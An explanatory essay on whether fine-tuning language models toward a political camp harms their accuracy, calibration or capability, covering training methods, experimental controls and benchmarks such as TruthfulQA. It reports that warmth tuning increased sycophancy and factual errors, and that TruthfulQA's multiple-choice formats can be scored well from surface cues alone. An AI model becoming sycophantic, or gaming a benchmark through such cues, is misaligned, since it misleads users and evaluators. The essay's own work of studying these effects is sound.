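# Does Training a Language Model Toward a Political Camp Make It Less Truthful or Less Capable?

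## What partisan tuning is and what it might cost

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok run on these models. Partisan tuning is the further training of an existing model so that its answers favour one political camp. Campaigns, partisan media and advocacy groups all have uses for a model that argues their side, and the tuning is neither very hard nor very expensive. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, used modest computing power and a fairly small body of text to move one copy of an OpenAI model to the left and another to the right.

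Training can change a model's stance, meaning the side its answer takes on a contested question. It is less clear what else changes. A model trained to argue against gun control might also start to get crime figures wrong, give wrong figures with more confidence, or get worse at logic puzzles (this is less plausible, but researchers have checked). It might also adopt positions on abortion or trade that it wasn't trained to take, an effect called spillover. The answer also matters to companies, most visibly xAI, which markets Grok as truth-seeking.

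### How a model comes by its answers

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts a vast body of text well. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts, and arguments from across the political spectrum, but it is poor at answering questions. When Rozado gave five base models political questionnaires, an average of 42% of their responses contained no usable answer.

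The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects questions with well-written answers and trains the model to produce answers like them. Preference training then uses pairs of answers to the same question, where a person or another model has picked the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method for this (DPO) that takes relatively little computation. DPO trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed reference copy of the model. Older methods first train a separate model to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the language model's answers.

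Nothing in these methods is political. If the written answers, or the preferred ones, come from one camp, the outcome is partisan tuning.

Retraining every weight of a large model is expensive, so people who adapt someone else's model often use low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). The method freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices, called an adapter, alongside them. For a layer with 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-8 adapter consists of two thin matrices whose product has the same shape, so the developer trains about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Freezing the original weights doesn't guarantee that the model retains its old knowledge in practice, because the adapter contributes to every answer, political or not.

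Role prompting does not change a model's weights. *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models* (Korver, Mostagir and Reda, 2026) compared DPO-tuned models with models that were only instructed to act as a left-wing or right-wing person. Deleting that instruction leaves the starting model (the model before any partisan tuning) intact. A falsehood from a model told to play a role is therefore weaker evidence of damage than the same falsehood from a tuned model given no role.

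### Which political answers can be wrong

Before counting errors, we have to decide which political answers can be wrong. The materials that Korver and colleagues used range from value judgements to checkable facts. The statement that there should be a federal carbon tax on fossil fuels is a value judgement, the question of what country Barack Obama was born in has a checkable answer, and the statement that universal healthcare has more benefits than drawbacks mixes the two.

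If tuning turns a model from a mild supporter of a carbon tax into an opponent, the model has not become less accurate, because whether to support the tax has no single correct answer. Two economists can agree on how far the tax would cut emissions and how much it would add to a heating bill, and still disagree about whether the cut is worth the cost. A test that marked the new stance wrong would only reward agreement with whoever wrote it. The reasons a model gives for its stance, however, can be factually wrong. If it opposes the tax on the ground that no country has ever tried one, that claim should count as an error whatever one thinks of the conclusion, because Sweden has had a carbon tax since 1991.

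Mixed claims are harder to judge. On universal healthcare, a left-tuned model might describe the people who would gain cover and omit the taxes that would pay for it, while a right-tuned model might dwell on the taxes and waiting lists and omit the people. Every sentence in both answers could be true, and a reader of either one would still get a one-sided picture. A true-or-false score doesn't measure this, so a tuned model can pass every factual test and still mislead people. Counting all one-sidedness as falsehood would be just as mistaken, since the people who tuned the model wanted it to argue for one side.

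### Accuracy, truthfulness, calibration, capability

Factual accuracy is the share of questions with a checkable answer that a model gets right. Truthfulness is slightly different and means asserting what is true and not repeating falsehoods. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. A model that answered every question with "No comment" would be perfectly truthful by this definition, but its factual accuracy would be zero. Similarly, a partisan model that only declined to state facts embarrassing to its camp would lose accuracy but remain truthful, while one that started repeating the camp's favourite myths would become less accurate and less truthful.

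Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions to test for what they call imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because people often write them. They judge answers by the literal truth about the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false even though astrologers would accept it. Korver and colleagues used part of this test and found that models prompted to play a right-wing role did noticeably worse on politically sensitive questions, particularly those on religion and conspiracies. Because the standard is so strict, some of the religious "errors" may be answers that a believer would give, which is a different failing from inventing a fact such as a president's birthplace.

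Calibration is the match between a model's stated or implied confidence and how often it is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always answers with 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, although nobody can tell in advance which of its answers are wrong. A model's confidence may appear in the probabilities it assigns to its words, in a statement such as "I am 80% sure", or in hedging and refusals, and these signals can conflict.

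The last of the four, general capability, is performance on tasks without political content, such as mathematics, logic or coding.

A model can lose one of these qualities and keep the others. Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions, gets 80 right and reports 80% confidence in each answer. After tuning, it gives the same answers but reports 95% confidence. It is just as accurate, repeats no new falsehoods and is as good at algebra as before, but its confidence is now a poor guide to when to believe it. Something similar seems to have happened to GPT-4 during reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older form of preference training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an average score on multiple-choice exams of 73.7% before this step and 74.0% after it, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the same report as evidence that such training damages calibration. Some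 individual scores changed more than the average, with the mathematics part of the SAT falling from 91.4% to 86.2% and the quantitative part of the GRE rising from 57.5% to 67.5%. Few people would notice if calibration got worse again in this way. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public documentation of nine more recent models and found no calibration figures.

Training can also make a model less accurate without making it less capable. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had a model rewrite chatbot replies in a friendlier tone, with instructions to preserve the content and its accuracy, and then fine-tuned five models on the result. Wrong answers rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points across four sets of questions on general facts, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.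 The Oxford Internet Institute's page of the same title (2026) gives the example of asking whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, while a warm one might begin by calling coughing an interesting response. Scores stayed about the same on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, except that the smallest model, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Testing the four larger models only on MMLU and GSM8K would therefore have missed their loss of accuracy.

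### Five rival hypotheses

If a left-tuned model is less accurate than its starting model, that alone is almost no evidence about the effect of political slant. The left-wing texts may have been sloppy, or any tuning on a small, narrow set of examples might have done the same damage. Telling these explanations apart requires a mirror pair and a neutral control. A mirror pair is two models tuned from the same starting model on the same questions, one with left-leaning answers and one with right-leaning answers. A neutral control is a copy of the starting model tuned in the same way on data without political slant. There are at least five hypotheses to compare, and they imply different results for these models.

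| Hypothesis | Mirror pair | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology itself distorts facts | Both models lose accuracy on political facts, each in favour of its own camp, even with carefully checked data; mathematics and logic hold up | No change |
| Low-quality partisan data does the damage | Losses follow the quality of the data, whichever the camp, and may reach non-political questions; better data removes them | No change if its data are sound |
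| Any narrow tuning does it | Both models lose by similar amounts, with no political pattern in the errors | Loses about as much as the pair |
| Nothing is lost | Stances move apart; accuracy, calibration and capability stay put | No change |
| Tuning corrects an existing lean | The model tuned against the lean gains accuracy overall; the one tuned further along it gains nothing or loses | No change |

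The argument for the ideology hypothesis is that language models imitate the associations in human writing. People who oppose a carbon tax in writing often also make claims about the climate, some of them false, and a model learns this association in pretraining. Training it on opinions alone, with no false sentences in the data, could then make the false claims more probable too. Rafailov and colleagues remark that a model should be aware of a misconception that half the population holds without asserting it half the time. Partisan tuning might change what the model asserts while leaving its knowledge intact. The warmth experiment is a partial precedent, since errors rose even though the rewriting instructions called for the facts to stay intact. But that experiment concerned tone, and whether training on a political stance has the same effect is an open question.

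Korver and colleagues lean towards the data explanation for their own results. Accuracy fell most in a right-tuned Mistral model, which they attribute to training data that came from social media and that nobody had checked for factual accuracy. The right-leaning data drew on Truth Social and the left-leaning data on Reddit communities, so either the political camp or the source could explain a gap between the two models. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) reports a loosely similar result, in which the accuracy of left- and right-leaning fact-checking bots depended partly on the web sources open to each. However, those bots differed in what they could look up, while Korver's models differed in what they were trained on.

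Ibrahim and colleagues tested the narrow-tuning explanation. They rewrote the same conversations in a cold, blunt style, fine-tuned three of their models on them, and found error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than the original models'. So fine-tuning alone did not cause the warm models' mistakes. But the three did not include Llama-8b, the only model with a clear loss on MMLU. Korver and colleagues tuned models of about that size, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and had no neutral control. They suggest that fine-tuning may have interfered with the original models' safeguards, which could happen with any data. Narrow tuning therefore remains a possible explanation for small models. It can also be part of the explanation. For example, if each model in a mirror pair loses 6 points and the neutral control loses 4, the partisan content accounts for only about 2.

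The hypothesis that partisan tuning causes no loss is the easiest to confirm by accident. If the tuning didn't really change the model's stance, the model will show no loss. A short test also can't reliably detect a small loss. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, which is larger than many losses worth knowing about.

The remaining possibility is that partisan tuning corrects an existing lean. Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models in the winter of 2023–24, and most of the tests placed most of the models left of centre. (The base models scored near the middle, but so did randomly chosen answers, so he treats that result as inconclusive.) If the lean brought factual errors with it, tuning a model to the right might remove some. But orientation tests mostly measure value judgements, so a score left of centre doesn't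 show that a model makes factual errors. Korver and colleagues also found a slight left lean in their starting models, yet they report that left-leaning tuning helped on politically sensitive questions, which correcting a left lean can't explain.

A gain in measured accuracy can also be misleading. A claim is congenial to a camp if it suits that camp, whether it is true or false. A right-tuned model that accepted every claim congenial to the right would do better on the true ones and worse on the false ones. If a test contained mostly true ones, the model's score would rise even though it had only acquired a new bias.

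## Building matched partisan models and confirming the shift

Researchers have tuned language models to the left and right many times, usually to show how easy it is, but few checked whether the tuning made the models less truthful or less capable. Their procedures are still the natural starting point for testing this. The choice of text, answers and training method determines which explanations for a drop in truthfulness or capability a later test can rule out.

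### Magazines, social media posts and politicians' statements

Rozado made three models from GPT-3.5. For RightWingGPT, he collected articles from magazines such as National Review and The American Conservative, and excerpts from books by writers such as Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell. For LeftWingGPT, he used magazines such as The Atlantic and The New Yorker, and books by writers such as Bill McKibben and Joseph Stiglitz. He also had GPT-3.5 write answers to political questions from each side, and added these to the data. The right-wing set had 31,848 snippets and 6.8 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), and the left-wing set had 34,434 snippets and 7.6 million tokens. He then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a model on each set, with two passes through the data.

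His third model, DepolarizingGPT, was trained on political writing with a programme of its own, so it is not a neutral control. The text came from a think tank called the Institute for Cultural Evolution, Steve McIntosh's book *Developmental Politics*, and synthetic answers meant to combine left and right. There was also far more of it, 17.1 million tokens in only 14,293 snippets, which averages about 1,200 tokens per snippet, against a little over 200 for the partisan models. If DepolarizingGPT had turned out worse at arithmetic than the other two, the length of its training texts would explain the result about as well as its politics.

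Rozado gave the three models the same 11 political orientation tests that he had given to off-the-shelf chatbots, and each model's scores shifted roughly to where he had intended. He did not test the models' factual accuracy or skills.

In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) collected right-leaning posts from Truth Social and left-leaning posts from Reddit communities. They had Llama-3-70B, a large open model from Meta, grade each post from 0 (no political content) to 3 (strongly expresses the desired ideology). For each post that scored high enough, the same model wrote an instruction that the post could plausibly answer. This gave them about 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning pairs of instruction and post.

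The raw posts were poor training data. A Llama-3-8B model tuned on them answered a question about protectionism, all in lower case, with "i don't think it's necessarily bad. i think it's necessary." A Mistral-7B model tuned on the left-leaning posts described itself as a libertarian. So Agiza and colleagues had the large model write two answers to each instruction, one for the camp and one against it, and used these as the preferred and rejected answers for DPO. The preference sets were smaller, with 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning examples. They trained LoRA adapters of rank 16 on a single Nvidia A40 GPU.

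In one of the right-leaning pairs, the instruction is to explain how the model makes sure its sources on geopolitical history are credible. The preferred answer relies on the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute, Fox News and Breitbart. The rejected answer recommends cross-checking several news outlets, academic journals and fact-checking websites. DPO on this pair makes the model less likely to recommend cross-checking, though a conservative might reply that the pair is about which outlets deserve trust, since the rejected answer also names the New York Times and the BBC. If a model tuned on such pairs gets more facts wrong, it's hard to say whether the cause is the conservative opinions or the lessons in how to treat evidence.

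To see whether the tuning had worked, Agiza and colleagues gave the models the Political Compass Test and five prompts, two of which were the same question about political ideology. GPT-4 scored the answers to the prompts from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). Agiza and colleagues did not test the models' factual accuracy or skills, though Korver and colleagues later audited models of this kind for accuracy.

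Both projects worked with two camps. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) tried for five: Progressive-Left, Left-Wing, Center, Right-Wing and Conservative-Right. They started with 250,760 statements by 447 American politicians from the website OnTheIssues.org. To place the politicians on the spectrum, they built a table of how often each member of Congress co-sponsored each other member's bills. They then applied singular value decomposition, a standard technique that extracts the main patterns from such a table. The second pattern usually lines up with left and right, and it gives every member a score between 0 and 1 (Kamala Harris gets 0.07). A clustering algorithm then divides the scores into five groups.

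GPT-4o rewrote the statements as first-person opinions, so that "Abolish the death penalty" became "I believe the death penalty should be abolished", and a GPT-4 model wrote a question to go with each. Paschalides and colleagues added exercises in ranking statements, filling gaps in party manifestos and identifying the subjects of bills. They tuned Phi-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in two stages, first towards a broad side and then towards a particular position. They did all the tuning on one Nvidia T4, a modest processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.

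Tuning separated the models at the extremes well but did not clearly separate neighbouring positions. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, the Progressive-Left and Center models ended up 7.38 points apart, compared with 2.44 points for untuned models that had only a role prompt. Progressive-Left and Left-Wing were about one point apart, a difference well within chance (p = 0.52). Someone who wants to compare losses in truthfulness or capability therefore probably has three distinguishable models rather than five.

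The training examples also included a standing instruction to reflect "ONLY your political views" and put them above all else. That instruction names no camp, but it could easily affect truthfulness. A neutral control would need the same instruction, because otherwise the instruction could also explain any errors. This problem did not arise for Paschalides and colleagues, who measured only political behaviour: how the models ranked statements, answered questionnaires and chose bills to co-sponsor.

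### Partisan models from 2025 and 2026

The models above are small and old. More recent projects start from newer models, and some design their comparisons more carefully.

*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) has the cleanest training setup, with left- and right-aligned versions of Phi-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B, each tuned with LoRA on 5,000 statements from English-language party manifestos. Human coders had already labelled the manifestos by policy issue, which made it possible to pick positions that one side defends and the other opposes, such as privatisation. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) covers right-tuned versions of Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5, scored partly on the IDEOINST dataset.

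*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) matches the topics instead. It tuned models separately on the Wikipedia and Grokipedia versions of the same 52,304 articles, so the models trained on the same subjects. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia that xAI generates with Grok. The two encyclopedias may well differ in accuracy and style as well as politics, so this is a comparison of sources and only loosely a mirror pair. The experiment tested how receptive the models were to users of different politics in a debate.

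*Digital Pantheon* (2026) describes models of political parties built from Gemma-3 27B, a Google model several times larger than most of the others here. Supervised fine-tuning on manifesto answers got the model to speak as the party ("we will..."), but this method only raises the probability of the target text, so under hostile questioning the model fell back into the neutral voice of an encyclopedia. Adding DPO, with neutral or opposing answers as the rejected ones, fixed this. The developers kept the learning rate low and chose the number of passes through the data to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities.

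This makes the model a more convincing partisan, but the method worries me more than the politics, because neutral, encyclopedic answers are often also accurate, and training that penalises them may penalise accuracy too.

Training a second version of the same model with only opposing partisan answers as rejected examples would show whether penalising neutrality itself does damage.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) comes closest to a complete comparison. It covers copies of GPT-4.1 tuned on right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers to economics questions, versions trained on an equal mix of partisan answers and generic material, and a version given only a role prompt. It also includes a mathematics test.

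### The models a fair comparison needs

Researchers need to run every test on the starting model in its default state, as well as on the tuned models. Paschalides and colleagues tested their untuned models only with a role prompt, so their results can't show how far tuning moved a model from its default answers.

The left and right models should be trained on answers to the same questions. In PoliTune, the left and right instructions came from different posts on different platforms, and Rozado's magazines chose their own subjects. If a right-tuned model is trained on more text about immigration and a left-tuned one on more about healthcare, their accuracy on those subjects may differ for reasons unrelated to slant. It is safer to fix a list of questions and have one writer, human or model, answer each from both sides, at similar length and with the same fact-checking.

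"Neutral control" can mean two things, and a good experiment would include both. A copy of the model tuned on cookery or programming questions shows how much accuracy is lost through tuning of any kind. A copy tuned on balanced answers to the same political questions shows how much is lost through training on politics without taking a side. If the second copy loses as much accuracy as the partisan models, the loss comes from the subject rather than the slant. The training answers for both controls should be as direct as the partisan ones, because otherwise the controls will also differ from the partisan models in how often they refuse to answer.

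The role-prompted version shows how much of a tuned model's behaviour the starting model could already produce on request.

| Models | Starting model tested | Opposed models | Control without slant | Role-prompted version | Facts or skills tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado | Yes | Yes, from different texts | No | No | No |
| Agiza and colleagues | Tracked during training | Yes, from different texts | No | No | No |
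| Paschalides and colleagues | Only with a role prompt | Five positions | No | Yes | No |
| Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* | Yes | Yes | Balanced economics answers | Yes | Mathematics |

All the tuned copies should get the same number of examples, tokens and training passes, and the same learning rate and adapter size. Published models often aren't matched this way. PoliTune's right-leaning preference set was about a fifth larger than its left-leaning one, and Paschalides and colleagues had 6,843 question-and-answer pairs for the Progressive-Left but 2,093 for the Center.

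An equal dose of training does not guarantee an equal shift. If the starting model already leans left, the same number of examples might move it further to the right than to the left, because there is more room. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, the two shifts were nearly equal. On a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left), for unseen questions like those in the training data, the left-tuned model scored 0.80 (0.26 above the starting model) and the right-tuned model scored 0.31 (about 0.23 below it). The left-wing role prompt moved the score by only 0.13, so comparing the role-prompted model's errors with the left-tuned model's would not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the strength of the stance. One remedy is to save copies of each model at intervals during training and compare them twice, once at equal dose and once at equal shift.

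### Checking that the stance moved

Researchers usually confirm the shift with political questionnaires. The most popular is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements such as "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong". A formula that the test's makers have not published converts the answers into an economic and a social score, each from -10 to +10.

To give such a test to a model, Rozado wrapped each item in randomly chosen neutral phrases, asked it in a fresh conversation, and repeated every test ten times. He used GPT-3.5 to match each reply to one of the permitted answers. Its matches agreed with his own reading for 93% of a sample of 119 chatbot replies, but agreement was only 56% for base models.

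Critics doubt that the scores mean much. Röttger and colleagues argued in 2024 that models answer differently when a test forces them to pick an option than when they can write freely, and that small changes of wording also change the answers. Rozado replied that his results were stable, since scores typically varied by only about 8% between retakes. Both can be right, because a test can be consistent and still inaccurate. Rozado's retakes all asked the model to choose from a fixed list, so they don't show whether it would express the same views when writing freely.

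Forcing a model to choose an answer also hides refusals. Wachter and colleagues tuned left and right versions of GPT-3.5 and of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and had them respond in free text to 105 political statements. Another model, Mistral-Small, sorted the responses into four degrees of agreement or a fifth category for declining to answer. Untuned GPT-3.5 declined 92.55% of the time, the left-tuned version 0.42% and the right-tuned version 1.66%. For Llama, the rate fell from 55.02% to 3.54% in the left-tuned version and 12.56% in the right-tuned version. Much of what a forced-choice questionnaire would record as a change of opinion may therefore be a drop in refusals. The study had no neutral control, so we also don't know whether training on direct answers about any subject would have had the same effect.

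They dealt with the problem by fitting two separate models from item response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations. The first gives the probability that a model declines statement *i*, which in its standard form is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i(\theta - \beta_i)}}$$

Here θ is the model's general tendency to decline, β is the value of θ at which a model declines this statement half the time, and α is how sharply the statement separates models that often decline from those that rarely do. The second uses only the answered statements and places each model between left and right. It gives more weight to statements that distinguish models well, which improves on adding up the answers. But the 630 sets of responses came from only six models, four of which the researchers had tuned to be partisan, so the weights may not carry over to other models.

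Asking a model directly about its politics is even less reliable. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models described themselves as centrist, but their answers to individual statements placed them on the libertarian left. Two of PoliTune's five prompts were direct questions of this kind.

Question wording can also bias the answers. Across ten models, *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that loaded terms usually had more effect in multiple-choice questions, while slanted premises usually had more effect in free text. Favourable wording moved answers by 0.74 points on average, and unfavourable wording moved them by only 0.23 in the other direction. A test that mostly worded left-wing policies favourably would therefore make every model look more left-wing than it is.

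Pairing questions so that "yes" is the left-wing answer to one and the right-wing answer to the other helps catch a model that agrees with everything. *Political Plasticity* (2026) does this. Its pair on same-sex marriage asks whether same-sex couples should have the same right to marry, and whether religious institutions should be able to refuse to perform the ceremonies. Plenty of people would say yes to both, so a pair like this doesn't measure the same opinion twice.

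Free text is closer to what users see, but someone has to classify it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a panel of judge models and counts an answer as liberal or conservative only if most of them agree. It then subtracts the percentage of conservative answers from the percentage of liberal ones. The difference is 6.3 points for the GPT responses in its sample (12.8% liberal, 6.5% conservative) and 7.0 points for Grok (20.4% liberal, 13.4% conservative). These results are almost the same, although Grok took a side far more often. Anyone checking a partisan model should therefore report all the shares, including the neutral ones.

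The choice of judge made little difference to the free-text results in *Framing the Narrative*, but judges can share a bias, so a sample of human ratings is also worth collecting. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, five annotators labelled the stance of balanced samples of responses. Ordinary readers can also help, since most participants in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* correctly recognised which way the fact-checking bots leaned.

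Researchers can also compare a model with real partisans. Paschalides and colleagues asked their models whether they would co-sponsor 1,000 bills and placed the results on the same scale as members of Congress. In every case, untuned models with a "Left-Wing" or "Right-Wing" role prompt scored more than one standard deviation further out than the average politician of that group. The tuned Mistral models scored within one standard deviation of the average for both groups. Role prompts may therefore produce caricatures, which might make more factual errors than a typical partisan would.

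### When neutral data moves the score

If a right-tuned model scores further to the right than its starting model on a well-run questionnaire, the right-wing content may not be what moved it. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for caution.

The researchers took four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3, Mistral, Falcon-3 and Gemma-3) and tuned a separate copy of each model on each of eight datasets. The datasets formed four pairs, each with one neutral dataset and one rich in political content: film reviews and news articles for classification; mathematics problems and political questions for question answering; general chats and chats about politics for conversation; and scientific papers and political news for summarising. They then gave every copy the Political Compass Test with ten different prompts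 and eight combinations of text-generation settings. Some copies could not answer all the questions, which left 2,693 complete results.

The prompts and the tuning mattered, but the settings hardly did. Across all models, tasks and both axes, the neutral data significantly shifted the score in 26 of 32 cases and the political data did so in 24. Kamal and colleagues conclude that the content of the data made no difference, and they got similar results with a second questionnaire, the 8 Values Test.

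The experiment doesn't show that partisan tuning has no more effect than tuning on mathematics problems. Counting significant shifts ignores their size and direction, which often differed. News articles moved Mistral's economic score by 3.29 points, compared with 0.43 for film reviews. General chats moved its social score by 2.10 points, while political chats moved it by 0.54 in the opposite direction. The political datasets also weren't selected to argue for one camp. The news articles, for example, came with left, right and centre labels.

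The p-values come from giving each copy the test up to 80 times, so they show that the particular copy tested differs from its starting model. They are much weaker evidence that a second copy, tuned on the same data with a different random seed, would move the same way.

Training on mathematics problems moved Llama-3's economic score by 3.20 points, while training on political questions and answers moved it by 0.40. Without a neutral control, a researcher could easily mistake a 3.20-point shift for successful partisan tuning.

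The remedy is to measure each partisan model against the control as well as the starting model. Suppose the starting model scores -3 on the economic axis, where negative numbers are left. After tuning, the left model scores -5, the right model +2 and the neutral control -1. The right model moved 5 points from the starting model and the left model only 2, so the right-wing data looks far more powerful. But the right model is 3 points from the control and the left model is 4. The gap between the two partisan models is 7 points either way, which is a good reason to report it first.

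A single neutral control may not be enough, though. Llama-3's economic score moved by 0.45 points after training on film reviews, 0.53 after scientific summaries, 2.17 after general chats and 3.20 after mathematics, all in the same direction. The choice of control could therefore change the estimated effect of the partisan content by almost 3 points. Training on two or three neutral datasets in the same question-and-answer format as the partisan data, with more than one random seed for each, would show how far the score drifts without political content.

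## Choosing factual questions that do not favour one camp

Even when two matched models have really shifted in their stances, the choice of factual questions can determine which one looks less truthful. Suppose each model in a mirror pair accepts 20% of the false claims that suit its own camp and 5% of those that suit the other. If a test has 70 false claims that suit the right and 30 that suit the left, the right-tuned model will accept 15.5 on average (14 plus 1.5) and the left-tuned model 9.5 (6 plus 3.5). The right-tuned model makes over 60% more errors on this test, although the two are equally gullible. With 50 claims from each side, both would accept 12.5 on average.

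A set of factual questions can favour one camp without anyone intending it. People who write such questions tend to use falsehoods they have noticed, and most people notice their opponents' falsehoods more readily than their own.

### What TruthfulQA covers and how it is scored

TruthfulQA is still the best-known test of popular falsehoods. Its questions fall into 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Lin and colleagues wrote them all. They first drafted questions that they expected some people to get wrong, tested them on GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at the time, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used that experience to write 380 more without testing them on the model. Each question has a set of true answers, a set of false ones and a supporting source, such as a Wikipedia page.

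This procedure makes the test hard but doesn't balance it politically. The filter kept the myths that GPT-3, a model from 2020, tended to repeat, so if GPT-3 had learned more myths from one camp, the test would contain more of that camp's myths. Some questions clearly have a political side. One asks what cold weather tells us about global warming, and GPT-3 answered that global warming is a hoax. Most questions have no political side, like the one about what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot.

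The test also has little on the subjects that partisans argue about most. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, searched it for political content. They flagged 77 examples on the domestic economy, 40 on healthcare and 27 on drugs, but none on immigration, election fraud or party politics. A partisan model could therefore learn many false claims about immigration without its score falling.

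In the original format, the model writes a sentence and a person judges whether it is truthful and whether it is informative. Both judgements matter because a refusal counts as truthful. At best, 58% of GPT-3's answers were truthful, but only 21% were both truthful and informative. For a human volunteer with internet access, the figures were 94% and 87%. The distinction is especially important for partisan models, because Wachter and colleagues found that partisan tuning can sharply reduce refusals. A starting model that often declines to answer is scored as truthful each time. The tuned version answers more questions and gets some wrong, so it looks less truthful even if tuning taught it no new falsehoods. Reporting the share of truthful answers alongside the share that are also informative makes this effect visible.

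Human judges are expensive, so Lin and colleagues also trained a smaller GPT-3 model, "GPT-judge", to mark answers. It agreed with human markers on 90–96% of answers from models it had not seen in training. That is good enough to rank models that differ by 20 points, but an error rate of 4–10% could hide the effect of partisan tuning, particularly if the judge errs more often on one camp's phrasing. The answer key is also imperfect. An outside checker disagreed with it on 7 of 100 questions, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these disagreements were the checker's mistakes.

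### Scoring well without knowing the answers

Many researchers use the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA because it needs no judge, but it has worse problems. The original version gave one correct answer and four or five wrong ones. The wrong answers were often paraphrases of each other, so a model could do well by picking the odd one out. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner calculated that simple rules of this kind could in theory reach 79.6% without seeing the question.

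The test's creators responded in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025) with a version that has one true and one false answer per question. They doubt that models had been exploiting the flaw, partly because nearly all models scored higher with two options than with the full list. That is weak evidence, since guessing alone gets 50% right with two options and at most 20% with five or six. It is more reassuring that models ranked similarly on both versions.

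In the two-answer version, an answer's style still hints at whether it is true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that a simple classifier picks out true answers with 68.9% accuracy using only six surface features of the answers, such as length and hedging. Negation is the most useful clue, as 25% of the true answers open with a negative word such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. Partisan tuning could easily make a model blunter or more inclined to contradict people, which would change its score for reasons unrelated to its beliefs. Removing the most revealing pairs leaves 476 of 790, on which the same classifier scores 52.2%. Models rank in almost the same order on the cleaned set as on the full one.

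When TruthfulQA came out, larger models did worse on it because they were better at imitating popular errors. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that the top scorers are now often the most capable models in general. A lower score after tuning could therefore mean that the model has started repeating myths, or just that it knows less. Lin and colleagues had a technique that helps tell these apart. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia with the same form. A model that gets worse on both versions has probably lost knowledge or skill, while one that gets worse only on the original questions has a problem with truthfulness.

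### How to balance a set of claims

A test of partisan models needs both true and false claims that suit each camp. If all the claims were false, a model that denied everything would get full marks. The true claims that suit one camp are also uncomfortable facts for the other.

| | Suits the left | Suits the right |
|---|---|---|
| True | The Earth's average surface temperature has risen since 1900 | Murderers in the US use handguns far more often than rifles |
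| False | Most inmates of US state prisons are there for drug offences | Most immigrants in the US are there illegally |

(Handguns suit the right because gun-control campaigns often concentrate on military-style rifles.)

The claims in each cell must be equally hard as well as equal in number. If the false left-wing claims are obscure statistical errors and the false right-wing ones are outlandish conspiracy theories, the right-tuned model will have the easier test. It's safer to match the claims on how often ordinary people get them wrong, using a survey with equal numbers from each camp, than on how often the starting model does. If the starting model's errors already lean politically, matching on them would remove the evidence of that lean.

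The wording should match too. Each claim can appear once as an assertion and once as its denial, so that a tendency to answer "No" helps on half the items and hurts on the other half. Statistical claims also need a date. TruthfulQA includes a question about whether more than 20% of Americans have passports, but doesn't specify the year.

When one organisation both writes and marks a test, as with the Just Facts test of chatbots including Grok, readers may suspect that it reflects the organisation's own views. Official statistics, court records and the texts of laws are better sources for the correct answers, because people in both camps rely on them when arguing with each other. A panel with members from both camps can check each item, but if each side has a veto, it could strike out every fact it dislikes and leave only questions that are fair but useless. Getting the panel to agree on the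 sources before anyone writes a question prevents most of these vetoes, and publishing the rejected items lets outsiders check those that remain.

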